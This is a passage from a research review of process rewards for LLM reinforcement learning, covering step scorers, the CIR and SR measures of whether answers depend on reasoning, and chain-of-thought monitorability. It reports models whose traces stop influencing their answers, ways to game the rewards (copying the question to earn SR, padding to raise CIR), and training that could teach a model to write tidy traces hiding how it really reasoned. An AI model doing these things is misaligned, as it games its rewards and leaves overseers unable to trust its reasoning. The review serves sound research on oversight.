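*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents PROGRS, a method that adds step scores to the advantage but first removes the bonus that wrong solutions would get on average. For each question, it subtracts the mean score of the wrong rollouts from each wrong rollout's score. In the paper's example, a fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736 and the mean was 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093.

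With a 1.5B model, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for DAPO with twice as many rollouts. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 67.8%. With a 7B model, PROGRS beat the stronger DAPO run on MATH-500 (81.5% to 77.3%) but lost on AMC 2023 (57.0% to 66.0%). Correct rollouts keep their full scores, so PROGRS favours sound solutions over lucky ones only if the PRM scores the sound ones higher.

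VeriGate is stricter and uses step scores only when every rollout on a question is wrong. It then adds each step's score to those of all later steps and compares the sum with the group average to set that step's reward. Across six benchmarks, a 1.5B model averaged 27.8% accuracy with VeriGate and 24.8% with GRPO. A 7B model averaged 43.6% and 42.0%, respectively. When Agrawal and colleagues used step scores on every question, the smaller model's average fell to 21.7%.

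Comparing scores within a group still favours long solutions, because their early steps have more later scores to add up. VeriGate also does nothing about lucky answers, because it ignores the PRM whenever any rollout is correct.

### Whether answers can teach soundness

A scorer trained on answer labels can detect flaws that a solution's final answer does not reveal. For example, simplifying a fraction by crossing out shared digits gives the wrong answer for most fractions, so a scorer trained on many such attempts could learn to mark that step down even when the answer is right. Ordinary RLVR discourages the habit only gradually, whereas a scorer could penalize the step directly.

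This works only if the unsound step usually leads to wrong answers. If the formulas in the training problems are all true, for example, generalising from three cases never produces a wrong answer, so no number of answer labels will count against it. A scorer might still give this step a low score because of what it learned from ordinary text beforehand, but training on answer labels would push the score up.

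The mathematics of PRIME suggests the same limit. The token rewards add up to $r(y)$, and Cui and colleagues show that with perfect training this sum would equal the outcome reward plus a constant. A solution that reached the right answer by luck would then earn the same total as a sound one. They describe the token rewards as a form of reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

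*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of scorer, found that adding *Math-Shepherd* step labels did not improve it. One would expect this if both methods extract much the same information from answers.

Zhang and colleagues measured the limit directly, using 521 ProcessBench solutions that have correct answers but contain a wrong step. They gave the four problem sets equal weight in their average, but one set contributed only seven solutions, so the table pools all 521 instead. EurusPRM here is the first version of the scorer that Cui and colleagues trained in advance.

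| 7B scorer | Labels | Wrong step found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 3.6% |
| EurusPRM | Answers to whole solutions | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, where a model judge agreed | 55.7% |

EurusPRM's figure overstates its ability to find errors. It correctly reported no errors in only 20% to 42% of error-free solutions, depending on the problem set, compared with 86% to 95% for the scorer trained on human labels. A scorer that flags most solutions will find some real errors by chance. The scorers also differ in how much data they were trained on, but the ranking suggests that a scorer learns little from answers alone about the errors that matter most here.

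The best scorer in the table learned from more than answers, because a 72B model had also checked its training labels step by step. PROF and VeriGate mainly used this PRM, and PROGRS used a recalibrated version of it. Any improvement in soundness from these methods may therefore come from the 72B model's checks. Ye and colleagues also ran PROF with a weaker 1.5B PRM and reached 51.0% accuracy, close to the 51.7% with the stronger one, but they reported flaw rates only for the stronger one.

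## Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

A scorer can approve every step of a solution even if the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote any of them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, measures whether answers depend on the reasoning that precedes them and uses the measurements as rewards.

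### Two measurements

To calculate Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), the researchers cut a trace off after its first $k$ tokens and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability it then gives to the answer it originally chose, and $p_T$ the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens. CIR is the average difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

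JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose two models write exactly the same solution to the problem of the car that drives out at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h. In the table, the solution is cut off after each of its four steps. The probabilities are invented, and the largest possible divergence is 1.

| Solution cut after | Model A, probability of 48 | Divergence | Model B, probability of 48 | Divergence |
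|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each leg as 120 km | 5% | 0.79 | 97% | 0.00 |
| Finds 2 hours for the way out | 10% | 0.69 | 97% | 0.00 |
| Finds 3 hours for the way back | 60% | 0.19 | 98% | 0.00 |
| Divides 240 km by 5 hours | 98% | 0.00 | 98% | 0.00 |
| CIR | | 0.42 | | 0.00 |

Model A works out the answer as it writes, while model B already has it before it starts writing. Nobody could tell them apart by reading the solution.

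Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) asks whether the trace contains enough to reach an answer. The researchers delete the stated answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. If $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$ are the two answers that this verifier gives,

$$\mathrm{SR} = \mathbf{1}[a_{\text{with}} = a_{\text{without}}]$$

which is 1 when the answers match and 0 when they differ.

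The four steps in the table would score 1, because the verifier can divide 240 by 5 without seeing the question. A trace with only the instruction to divide the total distance by the total time would score 0, because the verifier would need the numbers in the question to get 48.

Neither measurement tests soundness. If a model actually simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, its answer depends on that step, and a verifier that follows the same step will also get 1/4. The verifier's prompt includes an instruction to follow the reasoning exactly, but none to check whether the steps are right.

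### What outcome training did

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems whose answers a program can check. The tasks included rotating a matrix, decoding a cipher and solving a small sudoku. CIR fell during training on 19 tasks, and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means that cutting the reasoning short on those tasks made almost no difference to the answer.

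Some traces no longer contained any reasoning. Given a Futoshiki puzzle, in which the player fills a grid with numbers, the trained model wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the correct numbers. A Llama model trained on the same task copied the phrase "reasoning process here" from the prompt.

To test whether such traces improved accuracy, the researchers trained fresh copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the reasoning models were on average about 5 points less accurate than the direct ones. On tasks where either measure ended higher, the reasoning models were 18 points more accurate. The model had apparently learned to answer without using the trace on some tasks, and an outcome reward does not train it to keep the trace useful. On such tasks, sound and unsound traces are followed by the right answer equally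 often, so Wen and colleagues' theorem that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning does not imply any advantage for sound traces.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The 1.5B model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while SR generally rose for the 7B model.

The hardest MATH problems were an exception, with accuracy rising from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. But the paper's example of an improved trace reaches the right answer by luck. The question asks for the area between the graphs of y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which enclose a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which is the wrong shape but has the same area. Its trace is longer and more explicit than the one from before training, and a reader who follows it will get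 the right answer, but the reasoning is unsound.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) separate usefulness from validity more rigorously in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained very small models to imitate solutions to synthetic word problems, where a program can check every step. When trained on valid solutions, the models almost always wrote valid traces for problems like those in training. But on the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantities.

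The researchers then shuffled some of the words in a tenth of the sentences in the training solutions. The model trained on these never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on intact solutions. Models trained on solutions to entirely different problems did no better than chance on these, so training on the garbled solutions evidently still helped, which means a trace can help a model without being a valid argument.

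### Raising both measures

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first tried training the model on examples of good reasoning. They chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini explain solutions as if to a student. The model learned to imitate these explanations, with the final answers removed, before it trained on outcome rewards.

| Expert explanations | CIR after training | SR after training |
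|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% without explanations to 50–63% with the larger sets. A few dozen explanations take little effort to produce, but they come from a stronger model and teach methods for solving the tasks as well as a way of writing. The comparison does not separate these effects.

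The other approach needs no expert. It adds one of the measures to the outcome reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

To save time, the researchers calculated CIR from about ten cuts per trace instead of cutting at every token. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 1, each reward raised the measure it was based on and generally the other one too, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. Three more runs with a CIR reward gave the same result for accuracy, although those models learned more slowly at first. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks that the model could hardly solve to begin with.

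CIR takes less compute than SR because it uses only the model's own probabilities. SR requires two verifier calls for every rollout, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the SR runs.

A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, since the verifier would then have the question both times. The researchers also scored the trained models with a stricter version, SR−, which deletes any restatement of the question as well as the answer. For example, a trace that says a car drives out at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h, and that average speed is total distance divided by total time, passes SR but fails SR−, because only the formula for average speed is left after the deletion. The trained models' gains persisted under SR−, so copying the question did not account for all of them.

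CIR has a similar weakness that the paper does not test. Because it averages over the whole trace, it rises if the model takes longer to reach the decisive step. Adding four lines of restatement before model A's solution, each leaving the probability of 48 at 5%, would raise its CIR from 0.42 to 0.60. In the 1.5B model, the correlation between trace length and CIR was 0.7. This may be because longer traces contain more work, but a control for padding would help.

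The rewards can also favour poor reasoning. With $\alpha$ at 1, a wrong answer with a self-contained trace receives the same reward as a correct answer with a vague one. In one sample, the model trained with SR adds two hexadecimal numbers, gets a nine-digit result and then answers −a. The trace contains many specific calculations, but the answer does not come from them.

### A study that found the opposite

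Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, concluded that RLVR brings models closer to an ideal in which the reasoning determines the answer. They ran two tests. One replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning, which should change the answer if the model relies on what it wrote. The other added a misleading remark to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, but left the reasoning alone. This should have no effect. The size of each effect is the share of accuracy lost:

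$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

A task counts as ideal if random reasoning has a statistically significant effect and the misleading remark does not. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 2,000 steps and tested it on six tasks, the last three of which involve logic.

| Task | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of misleading remark | Ideal |
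|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% | No → no |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% | No → no |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% | No → yes |
| ProofWriter | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% | No → yes |
| FOLIO | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% | Yes → yes |
| LogiQA | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% | No → yes |
| Average | 61.2% → 58.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% | 1 → 4 tasks |

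The number of ideal tasks rose from one to four because the model became harder to mislead, while its reliance on its own reasoning fell slightly on average. The count also depends on how many questions each test has. Before training, the remark had a larger effect on FOLIO than on LogiQA, but only the effect on LogiQA was statistically significant, probably because LogiQA has 600 questions and FOLIO has 204.

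The two studies also measure different kinds of dependence. Cutting a trace short tests whether the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer, while replacing the reasoning tests whether the model will follow a bad trace. Model B in the car example does not need its solution, but it might still answer 50 if someone replaced that solution with one that leads to 50. It would then have a CIR of zero but count as dependent under Fu and colleagues' test.

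The tasks probably explain part of the disagreement, since Fu and colleagues trained on mathematics, where Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also saw CIR rise. Model size does not explain it, because both studies trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model. Fu and colleagues have stronger results for larger models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were both ideal on five of six tasks, compared with an average of 30% for five models without reasoning training, but the two groups differ in much more than RLVR.

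Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, help to reconcile the findings. They planted hints in questions and checked whether another model could tell from the reasoning when a hint had influenced the answer. RLVR often made this easier, especially in the first 300 training steps, but the gains depended on the training data. Models with larger gains attended more to the prompt, and often attended less to the reasoning when producing the answer. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come mainly from answers relying more on the reasoning. However, attention is only a rough guide to what affects an answer, and for one of their two models, a direct test of whether the answer follows the reasoning agreed well with the hint test.

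### Why overseers need reasoning that matters

Developers monitor reasoning traces, often with another language model, to catch misbehaviour that actions and answers alone would not reveal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs. But if the answer does not depend on the trace, a trace that shows no misbehaviour is no evidence that the model reached its answer acceptably.

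In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say their team at Google DeepMind is fairly optimistic because unfaithful reasoning tends to occur on easy tasks, where the model does not need to write anything down. On a hard task, they argue, the model has to use its trace, so the trace must contain relevant information. The ReasoningGym results fit this argument, because models stopped relying on their reasoning mainly where direct answers worked just as well. Shah and Farquhar add that the argument does not show whether people can understand the information. CIR tests whether the model needs its trace, and SR partly tests whether others can use it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that a link between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

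Overseers also have a different goal from a developer who rewards sound reasoning. They want the trace to show how the model found its answer, even if it simplified 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. A reward for sound reasoning could teach the model to stop using this trick, but it could also teach the model to keep using it while writing a proper division in the trace, which would make the trace look better but record the model's reasoning less accurately.

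*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, calls readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety. OpenAI's 2026 statement *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which Korbak co-wrote, warns that optimising reasoning directly could make it harder to monitor. The company also restates its commitment not to do this to its frontier reasoning models. Shah and Farquhar describe a more conditional approach. Their team developed a framework for deciding when such training is safe.

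Most proposals for rewarding sound reasoning are risky by OpenAI's standard, including rubrics, step scores and probably SR and CIR. Rewarding answers alone avoids direct pressure on the trace, but the reasoning can still become less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies faulty rewards as another cause, and notes concerns that grading the output may affect the reasoning because the same model writes both. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning can become obscure without any pressure on it, and that a training objective designed to keep it informative can prevent this. Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on might therefore help oversight, but Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did not test whether a monitor learned more from their models' traces. Xiong and colleagues' planted hints would be a suitable way to test this.

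### Rewarding looks or rewarding use

A signal rewards use if the score depends on how the reasoning text affected a model's answer. It rewards looks if the score would be the same whether or not the model used the text to reach its answer. Looks here include the validity of the reasoning as well as its style.

| Signal | What raises the score | Looks or use |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | A correct answer | Neither |
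| Rubric, model judge or PRM | Steps that the scorer approves | Looks |
| Evidence Gain | Text that makes solutions to other problems easier to predict | Looks |
| SR | Text that leads another model to the same answer with or without the question | Looks |
| Cetin and colleagues' teacher reward | Text that makes the solution probable for a student model | Use, but by the student |
| Success rate of continuations from a step | A step that improves the model's chance of succeeding | Use |
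| CIR | An answer that changes when the trace stops early | Use |

The table helps explain why none of these signals is enough alone. A model can write a valid derivation that its answer doesn't depend on, or base its answer on an invalid one. Rewarding both validity and dependence would require combining a check of the steps with a measure such as CIR.

A scorer that only reads the text also cannot easily replace a measure of how much the answer depends on the reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled solutions from every step to find the steps that changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution, the model twice suspected an error, in two sentences that looked equally important. The first suspicion changed nothing, while the second led the model to find a sign error and raised the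 chance from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues trained language models to identify consequential steps from the text. Fewer than 3% of the steps in their main test were consequential. On solutions with wrong answers, the models scored about 0.3 on a measure that penalizes both missed steps and false alarms, roughly half the maximum that noise in the data allowed. On correct solutions, they scored at most 0.10, although the noise allowed a maximum of at least 0.51.

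A step with no measured effect can still be logically necessary, because the model may be certain to write that step or an equivalent one anyway. Even so, the result is a problem for PRMs trained on continuation counts. The counts measure whether the model uses a step, but the PRM's only input is text, and it is likely to lose most of that information in correct solutions, some of which reach the answer by luck.
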